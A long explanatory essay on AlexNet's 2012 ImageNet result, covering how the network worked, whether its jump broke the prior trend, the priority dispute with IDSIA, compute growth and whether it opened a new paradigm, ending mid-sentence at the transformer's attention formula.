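# Whether AlexNet opened a new approach to AI, and whether deep learning can reach general intelligence

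## What did AlexNet do in 2012, and what made it possible?

AlexNet is a neural network that identifies objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. In 2012 they entered it in ImageNet, a yearly image-recognition contest, where it made about 40% fewer errors than the runner-up. By 2014 almost every team in the contest had switched to the same kind of system. These systems were built with deep learning, which means training a neural network of many layers by adjusting its connection weights step by step to reduce its errors on examples. Over the following decade, deep learning became the usual way to build artificial intelligence, including the large language models behind today's chatbots.

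### Neural networks and backpropagation

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results together with a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a fixed curve $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

In an image recogniser, the first layer takes in the brightness of the pixels, each later layer takes in the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces a score for every possible label. The weights and constants are called the network's parameters. They start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than chance.

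Training needs a measure of how wrong the answers are, called the loss, $L$. For each weight $w$, the training program computes the gradient $\partial L/\partial w$, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. It then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction to the gradient: $w \leftarrow w - \epsilon\,\partial L/\partial w$. The learning rate $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over many examples, and the loss gradually falls.

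Networks with one layer of adjustable weights date from the late 1950s, and researchers soon found them too limited for complicated patterns. Deeper networks were more promising, but a weight in the middle of a deep network affects the answer through every layer after it, and nobody had an efficient way to train such a thing. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history of the period, Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised the solution in a 1986 paper, though others had found the basic idea before them. The solution is backpropagation. Suppose layer $n$ computes its output $x_n$ from its weights $w_n$ and the previous layer's output, so that $x_n = F_n(w_n, x_{n-1})$. Once the program knows how the loss depends on $x_n$, the chain rule of calculus supplies two more gradients:

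$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_n} = \frac{\partial F_n}{\partial w_n}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_n} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{n-1}} = \frac{\partial F_n}{\partial x_{n-1}}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_n}$$

The left-hand equation gives the correction for this layer's weights, and the right-hand one gives the starting point for the same calculation one layer back. A single sweep from output to input therefore yields the gradient for every weight in the network.

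### Convolution

A layer that connects every neuron to every pixel works poorly for images because it needs a huge number of weights and has to learn separately to detect the same edge in the top left corner and in the bottom right. Convolution addresses both problems by sliding a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computing a weighted sum at each position. Because the weights stay the same, one filter detects one local pattern wherever it occurs.

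*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described LeNet-5, a convolutional network that read handwritten digits on bank cheques. Its first layer has six filters, each covering 5 × 5 pixels. Each filter has 25 weights and a constant, so the layer has 156 parameters, which it reuses across 122,304 connections. If each neuron in the layer had its own weights for all 1,024 pixels of the input, the layer would need nearly five million parameters. Convolutional networks also usually shrink the picture between convolutional layers by pooling, which replaces each small neighbourhood of outputs with its average or largest value, so that the exact position of a stroke matters less.

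### Hand-designed features

Unlike AlexNet, most image recognition systems before 2012 relied on features designed by hand. LeCun and colleagues had described the traditional system as two modules, a fixed feature extractor that programmers wrote and a general-purpose classifier that learned from examples. Most of the effort went into the extractor, which engineers had to redo for each new problem.

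The winners of the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests followed this recipe, and so did most of AlexNet's rivals. An Oxford entry described on ImageNet's 2012 results page is typical. The software took patches of each picture at closely spaced points and several scales, and described each patch in two ways. One description used SIFT, a hand-designed formula that records how strongly brightness changes in each direction, and the other recorded colour statistics. For each kind of description, the software then combined all the patches in a picture into a Fisher vector, a list of about 135,000 numbers expressing how those patches differ from a statistical model of patches in general. It joined the two vectors end to end, so each picture became about 270,000 numbers. Finally, a support vector machine for each category, such as whippets, found the weighted sum of those numbers that separated pictures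 in that category from all others by the widest margin. Training set the weights in this final stage and fitted the statistical model, but it did not change SIFT.

Such systems improved slowly. NEC's winning team missed the right label on 28.2% of images in 2010, and Xerox's missed it on 25.8% in 2011.

### ImageNet and CUDA

The contest grew out of a dataset that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began building in 2007. Her earlier dataset, Caltech 101, had about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, and it had convinced her that recognition improves with larger and more varied data. For ImageNet she took her categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and kept about 22,000 countable nouns. Her team entered the words into image search engines, adding synonyms and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to find more pictures.

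People then had to check every picture. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people anywhere can do small tasks for pay, cut that to two years. Several workers voted on each picture, and harder categories needed more votes, so "Burmese cat" needed more than "cat". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the contest, reports that a hand check of 1,500 test images found five wrong labels. The collection held 3.2 million images when Deng et al. (2009) first presented it in *ImageNet*, and 14,197,122 by August 2014.

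The contest used only part of ImageNet. In 2012 teams received about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories, 120 of them breeds of dog, and had to label 100,000 test images whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. Russakovsky and colleagues point out that PASCAL VOC, the contest that had set the standard until then, had 20 categories. A system could offer five guesses per image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

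Training on a dataset this large required a fast computer, and chips made for video games provided the speed. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations in parallel; in a game, its processors draw different parts of the screen at once. In 2006 the chipmaker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use those processors for any job that splits into small pieces. Nvidia had weather simulation and oil exploration in mind, but training a neural network is also such a job, because it consists largely of matrix multiplications. In 2009 Hinton's group used CUDA to get surprisingly good results in speech recognition. Hinton then asked Nvidia for a free graphics card, and the company refused.

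Hsu (2025) describes AlexNet's development in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Krizhevsky had already written CUDA code for convolutional networks and used it on a dataset of tiny images. A Swiss laboratory had also won several smaller contests in 2011 with its own GPU-trained network. Sutskever, who believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

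### The network, layer by layer

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), set out the design in full. The program scales each photograph so that its shorter side measures 256 pixels, cuts out the central square, and subtracts the average picture. It computes no features. The network receives the red, green and blue values of a 224 × 224 patch, which is 150,528 numbers, and passes them through eight layers:

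1. 96 convolutional filters of 11 × 11 pixels, moving four pixels at a time
2. 256 filters of 5 × 5
3. 384 filters of 3 × 3
4. 384 filters of 3 × 3
5. 256 filters of 3 × 3
6. 4,096 neurons, each connected to every output of the layer before (a "fully connected" layer)
7. 4,096 more of the same
8. 1,000 neurons, one per category, whose scores a final function turns into probabilities

Pooling follows layers 1, 2 and 5. The network has about 60 million parameters. Based on the filter sizes, the five convolutional layers hold only about 2.3 million of them, while the sixth layer alone holds more than half.

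AlexNet was too large for one of Krizhevsky's GPUs, an Nvidia GTX 580 with 3 gigabytes of memory, so he put half of the filters on each of two cards and let data cross between them only at certain layers. Filters in the third layer, for instance, take input from both cards, while those in the fourth and fifth take input only from their own card.

Most earlier networks used an S-shaped function such as tanh for the curve $f$. An S-curve is almost flat far from zero, so its gradient there is tiny and the network learns slowly. AlexNet uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, which outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its gradient therefore stays at 1 for positive sums, however large.

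With 60 million parameters and 1.2 million images, the network could easily have overfitted, memorising its training pictures and then failing on new ones. The team used two methods to reduce this risk. The first was data augmentation, which makes extra examples by altering pictures without changing what they show. The program cut 224 × 224 patches from random positions in each 256 × 256 image and mirrored some of them, which gives 2,048 variants per picture. It also shifted the colours slightly, as a change of lighting would. The second was dropout, which Hinton's group had only just developed. At each training step, it switches off a random half of the neurons in the sixth and seventh layers, so that no neuron can rely on particular others. After training, all of these neurons stay on and the program halves their outputs.

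Training took five to six days. The program went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times in batches of 128, and Krizhevsky lowered the learning rate by hand three times, when progress stalled. The first layer learned filters that respond to edges at various angles and to blobs of colour. SIFT's designer had specified similar features by hand, but AlexNet learned them from the images.

### The result, and why there are two figures for it

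SuperVision won with a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI that combined several hand-designed features, had 26.2%. Many sources, including the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), give AlexNet's error as 16.4%, while AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses 15.3%.

Both figures are correct because the team submitted two sets of predictions. The 16.4% entry averaged the predictions of five similar networks trained only on the contest's images. For the 15.3% entry, the team added two networks that it had first trained on the entire autumn 2011 release of ImageNet, with 15 million images in about 22,000 categories, and then tuned to the contest's 1,000 categories. The like-for-like comparison is 16.4% against 26.2%, since ISI also used only the supplied images and averaged several classifiers.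 A single AlexNet, the network shown in textbooks, scored 18.2% on the contest's validation images.

The gap between SuperVision and ISI is too large to be explained by luck. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test images, and their 99.9% confidence intervals for the error rate run from 16.0% to 16.8% for SuperVision and from 25.7% to 26.7% for ISI. In a separate analysis, the ImageNet organisers found SuperVision ahead in nearly all categories, so its lead did not come from a few easy ones.

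AlexNet scored slightly higher than the median of 81% correct among untrained volunteers tested by AI Impacts, but that test was informal and had only five participants. In the contest organisers' own test, a practised annotator had an error rate of 5.1%, which neural networks beat in 2015. The winning error rate was 2.25% in 2017, the final year of the contest's classification track.

### What each ingredient contributed

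The 2012 paper includes several ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters. Top-1 error in the table is the share of images for which the network's best guess was wrong.

| Ingredient | Compared with | Fall in top-1 error (points) | Fall in top-5 error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network on two GPUs | About half as many filters, on one GPU | 1.7 | 1.2 |
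| Response normalisation (damps a neuron when other filters respond strongly at the same spot) | None | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling windows | Windows side by side | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Colour shifts in training | None | Over 1 | Not given |
| Any one middle convolutional layer | The same network without it | About 2 | Not given |
| Averaging over ten patches of each test image | One patch | 1.5 | 1.3 |
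| Averaging five networks | One network | 2.6 | 1.8 |

No single effect in the table is nearly as large as the gap between AlexNet and its rivals. Larger size, normalisation and overlapping pooling together account for 2.7 points of top-5 error. Adding this to the 18.2% error of a single network gives about 21%, still some five points better than ISI. This estimate is rough because the effects of separate parts need not add up, but it suggests that most of the advantage came from using a deep network that learned all its features from more than a million images, which the table leaves out.

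Krizhevsky and colleagues did not report how much ReLU, dropout or random patches, three of AlexNet's best-known ingredients, reduced its error. They ranked ReLU first among their architectural choices but measured only its effect on speed. On a small test problem, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than one with tanh, and they wrote that they could not have experimented with networks this large using the older activation functions. They reported that the network overfits substantially without dropout, and that dropout roughly doubles the number of training steps. They also wrote that without the random patches, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller networks. So these parts mattered mostly because they made it possible to train a very large network in under a week on two gaming graphics cards.

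### What had changed since 1998

Set beside LeCun's digit reader, AlexNet looks familiar.

| | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with weights | 7 | 8 |
| Parameters | About 60,000 | About 60 million |
| Input | 32 × 32 pixels, grey | 224 × 224 pixels, colour |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |
| Neuron's curve | Scaled tanh | ReLU |
| Passes through the training images | 20 | About 90 |
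| Error | 0.95% (one guess) | 15.3% (five guesses, seven networks) |

LeNet-5 and AlexNet both learn their own features from pixels, by backpropagation, through a stack of convolutional and pooling layers. LeCun and colleagues had also already used data augmentation with LeNet-5, adding 540,000 distorted digits to the training set and reducing the error from 0.95% to 0.8%. AlexNet had a thousand times the parameters and twenty times the training images. Understanding AI describes it as simply far larger than its predecessor. That is a little too strong, because AlexNet also used ReLU and dropout, though both were useful because they made the larger network workable.

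In 1998 LeCun's group credited the previous decade's progress to cheap machines with fast arithmetic, large databases, and learning methods able to exploit both, which is the same explanation people now give for AlexNet's success. They had also trained LeNet-5 on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, and concluded that still more data would help. But 60,000 small grey digits were about as much as anyone had then, and attempts to apply such networks to larger and more complex images went badly. The 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* says that for deep networks to shine, "they needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation", and names Li's dataset as the essential missing ingredient.

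This history doesn't settle whether AlexNet's method was a new kind of method. Its design was mostly old, but its creators saw it as replacing programming with learning, which would be a large change even if the parts were old. Whether the method can reach general intelligence, the ability to do or learn the range of cognitive tasks that people can, is a separate question. Novelty wouldn't guarantee that, and an old idea might get there with enough computing power. In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues made a prediction only about the near term, when they expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

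## Was the 2012 result a jump or a point on a trend?

The best top-5 error in the ImageNet contest fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012, using the 16.4% error AlexNet reached when trained only on the contest's images. The 2012 drop looks like a break in the trend of winning error rates, but the work AlexNet built on seems to have developed more gradually. Its ideas had built up over decades, other groups had already trained deep networks on GPUs, and researchers' use of computing power may have started to accelerate before 2012.

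### Measuring the jump

AI Impacts has studied cases in which a technology may have jumped ahead of its past trend. It measures the size of a jump in years, by taking the time the improvement would have needed at the earlier pace and subtracting the time that actually passed. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives 3, 4 or 6 years for the 2012 contest, depending on the scale.

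The choice of scale matters because errors get harder to remove as they become rarer. Going from 50% to 49% is easier than halving an error rate of 2%, so steady progress probably doesn't mean losing the same number of points each year. It might mean that the error shrinks by the same fraction each year, in which case its logarithm falls in a straight line. Or the reciprocal might rise in a straight line, which means that the average number of images per mistake grows by the same amount each year. The arithmetic for all three is short:

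| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Change to 2011 | Change to 2012 | Years at the old pace | Less the year that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 4.818 | 4.689 | 4.036 | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal (images per mistake) | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 0.330 | 2.222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

All three results fall short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But the "old pace" is calculated from only two contests, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit can't show how reliable the slope is. If the 2011 winner had missed 26.8% of the images instead of 25.8%, the jump on the reciprocal scale would be almost 12 years, and AlexNet would pass the threshold. If it had missed 24.8%, the jump would be about 3 years.

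The 2012 runner-up is a third data point, and it makes the break look larger. ISI's hand-designed system had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. If that was the best the older methods could do, they had cut the error by 2 percentage points in two years. At that rate, AlexNet was almost ten years ahead of them measured by raw error, and about 17 years ahead measured by the reciprocal of the error. This assumes that the contest was equally hard each year and that no team with a stronger hand-designed system stayed out, but it suggests that the estimate of 3 to 6 years may be too low.

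Yearly contest results also leave out progress made between contests. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, July 2012) reported an earlier Toronto network with five convolutional layers, tested on the 2010 contest's images. Without dropout, this network learned its features from a million photographs but did no better than hand-designed systems. Its best guess was wrong 48.6% of the time, compared with 47.2% for the 2010 winner and 45.7% for the best published system. Adding dropout to one layer cut the error to 42.4%, a drop of about 6 points that the AlexNet paper does not measure separately. The finished AlexNet reached 37.5% on the same test, so the improvement came in at least two steps, a few months apart.

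### Neural networks on graphics cards before AlexNet

Until 2007, anyone who wanted to run a neural network on a GPU had to rewrite the calculation as drawing operations, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). Using this method, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung sped up a conventional network by a factor of about 20 in 2004, and a team led by Kumar Chellapilla sped up a small convolutional network by a factor of 4 in 2006.

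CUDA made larger experiments practical. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, worked with deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Their main difficulty was moving data between the computer's memory and the graphics card's. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices on the card took about 20 milliseconds, and these transfers took up 99.5% of that time. They therefore kept all the weights on the card and sent training examples in large batches. A model with 45 million weights could then process a million examples in 29 minutes, compared with more than a day on an ordinary dual-core processor.

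The speedup ranged from 12 to 72 times and was greatest for the largest models. Raina and colleagues cut the training time of a four-layer network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. The published deep belief networks they looked up had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights, and even AlexNet, three years later, had fewer than 100 million. They also argued that larger models and more data might bring very large gains in performance. But their main results were training speeds, which gave computer-vision researchers little reason to abandon SIFT.

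Speech researchers had better evidence for deep networks. After the Toronto group's GPU experiments of 2009, deep networks beat the standard statistical models of speech sounds on TIMIT, a small benchmark, and on several large-vocabulary tasks. Hinton and colleagues could cite three papers reporting such results before AlexNet entered the contest.

The closest precedent came from IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Switzerland. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) described a GPU program that cut the training time of large convolutional networks from months to days. The networks learned their features by backpropagation. The team's computer contained two GTX 580 cards, the same model that Krizhevsky used.

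A year later, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, averaged the predictions of several such networks and set records on a range of tests. On CIFAR-10, which consists of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, they reduced the best error from 18.5% to 11.21%. On German traffic signs, their error was 0.54%, about half the human rate. Their work on Chinese handwriting is perhaps the most telling, because it already combined a deep convolutional network, GPUs and a very large labelled dataset. It used 938,679 training images in 3,755 categories, compared with ImageNet's 1.2 million in 1,000. They reduced the error from 10.01% to 6.5%, and estimated that training without GPUs would have taken more than a year.

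### The argument over priority

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the IDSIA group, has long maintained that it started the revolution usually credited to AlexNet. His timeline, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), lists the ImageNet winner as a variant of his own group's network. He makes the full case in an anniversary essay, *2011* (2021). Dan Cireşan's network, which Schmidhuber calls "DanNet", won four contests in a row before AlexNet won one: Chinese handwriting and traffic signs in 2011, then outlining neurons in microscope images and detecting dividing cells in breast-cancer slides in 2012. He considers AlexNet a similar network with ReLU and dropout added. He traces ReLU to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1969 and dropout to a 1990 method by Stephen Hanson, and complains that the AlexNet paper cites neither. He accepts that both helped but says neither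 is needed to win vision contests. He writes that the only really important job at the time was to make known training methods much faster with GPUs.

The chronology supports him, since the IDSIA papers show that GPU-trained convolutional networks were winning before AlexNet. His claim about dropout is harder to accept for ImageNet, where the July 2012 network needed it to beat the hand-designed systems. AlexNet also worked at a larger scale. Its input images were 224 × 224 pixels, compared with 48 × 48 for IDSIA's traffic signs and Chinese characters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations, about nine times as many as the largest IDSIA network of 2011 in its database and nearly 500 times as many as the traffic-sign network.

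The usual reply to Schmidhuber is that ImageNet was the test that sceptics had agreed to accept. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley and one of those sceptics, recalls telling Hinton that neural networks would have to succeed on the real-world datasets that vision researchers used. By his account, neural networks had been doing well on MNIST and CIFAR, but the field regarded these as toy datasets, and its own favourite, PASCAL VOC, had too few pictures to train a large network. ImageNet was both respected and large enough. Even an impressive record on traffic signs could leave such sceptics unconvinced that neural networks would work on photographs of dogs and furniture.

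Malik thinks the main architectural features of deep learning, and so of AlexNet, date from the 1980s, when LeCun combined backpropagation with Fukushima's alternating layers, which were inspired by studies of the visual cortex. He counts ReLU, dropout and max-pooling as technical innovations, and gives large datasets and GPUs much of the credit for deep learning's success. He and Schmidhuber therefore agree on much of the technical history, but they differ over which result deserves the credit for what came next. Malik calls the AlexNet paper the one most responsible for the current wave of interest in neural networks.

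Even ImageNet didn't persuade everyone at once. Malik was at the 2012 workshop where the Toronto team presented its result, and he remembers that people were impressed but unsure how far it would generalise. They didn't know whether such a network could find objects within a scene as well as label a whole picture, or whether other laboratories could reproduce the result. Nobody could guarantee that gradient descent wouldn't settle on weights that were far from the best but that small steps couldn't improve. Within a year or two, Ross Girshick and colleagues had adapted AlexNet to locate objects and had the best results on PASCAL VOC. Students and companies were also getting reliable results from the same training method, and the lack of a theoretical guarantee no longer stopped anyone from using it.

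### The growth of training compute

If AlexNet marked a break in how researchers worked, the break might show in how much computing they used. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every 6 months. Over a decade, the earlier pace multiplies training compute by about 50 and the later pace by more than a million.

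That is a large change of pace, but Sevilla and colleagues found no visible discontinuity at the transition. The later doubling time is almost the same whether they start the new era in 2010 (5.6 months) or 2012 (5.7 months). Their data can't show whether AlexNet caused the acceleration or joined one already under way, because the dataset includes only seven systems from 2010 and 2011 and 19 from the six decades before that.

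AlexNet was not an outlier in compute. In Epoch AI's database, it used less than twice as much as the Toronto group's earlier dropout network, and somewhat less than a Google network of July 2012 that learned from frames of YouTube videos. Krizhevsky came strikingly close to Google's total with two gaming cards. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI suggested, without much confidence, that there was a "compute overhang" between 2010 and 2018. On this account, experiments were small compared with what available computers could handle, so once developers saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly without waiting for new hardware.

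The growth has continued since then, mostly because developers spend more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Better chips account for a modest part of this growth. Their performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about a billion times as much training compute as AlexNet, by Epoch AI's estimates.

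### Compute, data and algorithms after AlexNet

Later ImageNet systems offer a way to check how much of the improvement after AlexNet came from faster GPUs and larger datasets, as Krizhevsky and his co-authors had expected, and how much from better methods. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a formula to the records of more than a hundred image-recognition networks:

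$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D)$$

Here $P$ is the share of images for which a network's best guess is correct, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. $C$ rises with the logarithm of training compute and $D$ with the logarithm of the number of training images. Because the formula multiplies the two curves, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. Both $C$ and $D$ also rise with the year, so if a later network does better than an earlier one with the same compute and data, the formula treats the difference as algorithmic progress.

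Dividing up the credit for an improvement is awkward, because the gain from extra compute depends on whether one adds it before or after the better algorithm. Erdil and Besiroglu work through all six orders in which compute, data and year could change, and average the results. Economists call these averages Shapley values. Some of their estimates:

| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
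| AlexNet to ResNet-50 (2015) | 64.9% | 35.1% | No change in data |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 (2020) | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e (2022) | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |

Faster hardware accounts for only about a third of the progress in the first three years, when researchers were still improving the design quickly. Over the whole decade, compute and data together account for somewhat more than half. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months. They assume a constant rate of algorithmic progress and warn that they had too little data to test that assumption. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had earlier measured only the compute needed to match AlexNet, and found that it halved every 16 months. Erdil and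 Besiroglu expect the nine-month figure to be closer to the truth, partly because AlexNet's accuracy is low enough that older methods can also reach it with enough compute.

The effects of algorithms and compute can't be completely separated. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, added modern techniques such as ReLU and dropout to LeCun's 1989 digit reader. Its error fell by more than half with no additional data or compute, so some of the newer ideas would have helped even then. But when Karpathy tried a miniature vision transformer, the kind of network behind ViT-H/14 and ViT-e, with the same compute as the 1989 network, it performed badly. Some methods are useful only with enough compute, so a calculation that credits their gains to algorithms understates the contribution of hardware.

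### What changed suddenly

Technical progress was gradual both before and after 2012. The basic design took shape in the 1980s, GPU training improved from 2004 onwards, and much of the later progress on ImageNet came from methods that AlexNet did not have. The contest result was a jump in accuracy, but given the July 2012 network and IDSIA's work, the field would probably have made a similar one within a few years without Krizhevsky.

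Opinion changed much faster. Malik recalls a joke from when neural networks were out of favor that having "neural network" in a paper's title lowered its chances at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. By 2014 neural networks dominated the ImageNet contest. Investment followed in stages. Training compute began growing faster between about 2010 and 2012, and Sevilla and colleagues find a second shift in late 2015, when large companies began training models such as the Go-playing system AlphaGo with 10 to 100 times the compute of other models of the time.

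## Did AlexNet open a different way of building AI?

In the view of Krizhevsky and colleagues, AlexNet set off an "overdue paradigm shift". In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, they write that most vision researchers had assumed people had to design a vision system by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task, and that AlexNet showed otherwise. They recount that, around the time AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, the leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun's group on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

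The argument that AlexNet opened a different way of building AI combines three claims: networks learn their features rather than having programmers design them, the same training procedure works in many domains, and results keep improving as compute and data grow. If these claims are right, AlexNet moved researchers to a different kind of method, and GPUs were only the means of making that change.

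### The prologue and *The Bitter Lesson*

In the prologue, Krizhevsky and his co-authors claim only that learning beats programming for complicated tasks that involve combining many noisy cues, given enough computation and data. Recognising a dog is such a task, unlike adding up a bill, because no single measurement of fur or ear shape is enough to identify one.

The paper also reports a test on an older release of ImageNet, with 8.9 million images in 10,184 categories. A version of AlexNet with one extra convolutional layer had a top-5 error of 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published system. That is about a third fewer errors, close to AlexNet's advantage in the contest, and nobody had to design new features for the other 9,000 categories. Results improved as the team made the network larger and trained it longer, but they thought they still had many orders of magnitude to go before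 they matched the part of the human visual system that recognises objects.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, made a similar argument about the whole history of AI. Richard Sutton is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He starts from the exponentially falling price of computation. A typical research project is too short for this to matter much, so researchers treat their computing power as fixed, and the obvious way to improve a system is then to add human knowledge. He makes four observations about what happens next:

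1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that puts more computation into search and learning.

Image recognition fits this pattern well, since hand-designed features led until 2012, though they had almost stopped improving by then. But Sutton's essay makes AlexNet look less novel, because he considers it the latest of several examples. Chess programs had won through massive search in 1997, and statistical speech recognisers had beaten systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract long before that.

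The chess example is also less clear-cut than Sutton suggests. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote notes on the essay, points out that IBM's Deep Blue evaluated about 200 million positions per second but judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge. One feature gave a rook about half credit for a file blocked by a pawn if the pawn might capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critical in the second game of the 1997 match against Garry Kasparov. Two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without such features. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he admits he has no evidence. Sutton's claim is about what works "ultimately", so it gives researchers little idea of when to stop adding expert knowledge.

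### Object detection and the reuse of features

At the 2012 workshop, vision researchers argued over whether AlexNet's success would carry over to PASCAL VOC, where a system must also draw a box around each object. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) tested this with a system called R-CNN. An existing algorithm first proposes about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object. The program stretches or squeezes each region to 227 × 227 pixels, and a network with AlexNet's design turns it into 4,096 numbers. A support vector machine for each category then scores those numbers.

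To get round PASCAL VOC's shortage of pictures, Girshick and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet first, replaced the layer that chose between 1,000 categories with one for PASCAL's 20 categories plus background, and continued training on PASCAL's pictures. This second stage is called fine-tuning. The measure of success was mean average precision, which rewards a system for finding more of the objects with fewer false alarms:

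| System | Mean average precision, PASCAL VOC 2010 |
|---|---|
| Deformable part models, a popular older method | 33.4% |
| System with hand-designed features and the same region proposals as R-CNN | 35.1% |
| SegDPM, the previous leader | 40.4% |
| R-CNN | 50.2% |
| R-CNN with a final adjustment of the boxes | 53.7% |

The most useful comparison is between 35.1% and 50.2%, because both systems used the same regions and differed mainly in their features. The large gap, 15.1 percentage points, shows that the learned features carried over.

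But using a neural network was not enough by itself. Another group trained one to predict the boxes directly and scored 30.5% on the 2007 version of the test, compared with 58.5% for R-CNN. People still had to decide how to divide up the task, and R-CNN kept a hand-written algorithm for proposing regions.

Girshick and colleagues also cite work by Jeff Donahue's group, which used Krizhevsky's network without fine-tuning. Its features gave excellent results in classifying scenes, distinguishing closely related subcategories, and recognising objects in pictures from a different source than the training pictures. Vision researchers had already reused SIFT features across many tasks for a decade, but researchers can also adapt learned features to a new task. In the R-CNN experiments, fine-tuning added 8 percentage points.

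### Speech, translation and Go

Neural networks had started to change speech recognition before AlexNet. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a summer applying them to speech at Microsoft, and within months they had matched a system that the company had been developing for over a decade. In *Deep Learning for AI*, their Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton recall that by 2012 Google had used a deep network to improve voice search on Android phones. The networks behind these early successes were first trained on unlabelled data, one layer at a time, while AlexNet was not. These results are good evidence that deep learning works in more than one domain, but they did not come from AlexNet.

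Translation required a new component, called attention. When a network is choosing the next word of a translation, the words it needs may be anywhere in the original sentence. Attention lets it draw on whichever ones are relevant. Bengio and colleagues describe the version used in the transformer, a 2017 network design that later became the basis of large language models. For each word $i$, the network uses learned weights to compute three lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. In simplified form, the layer's output for that word is

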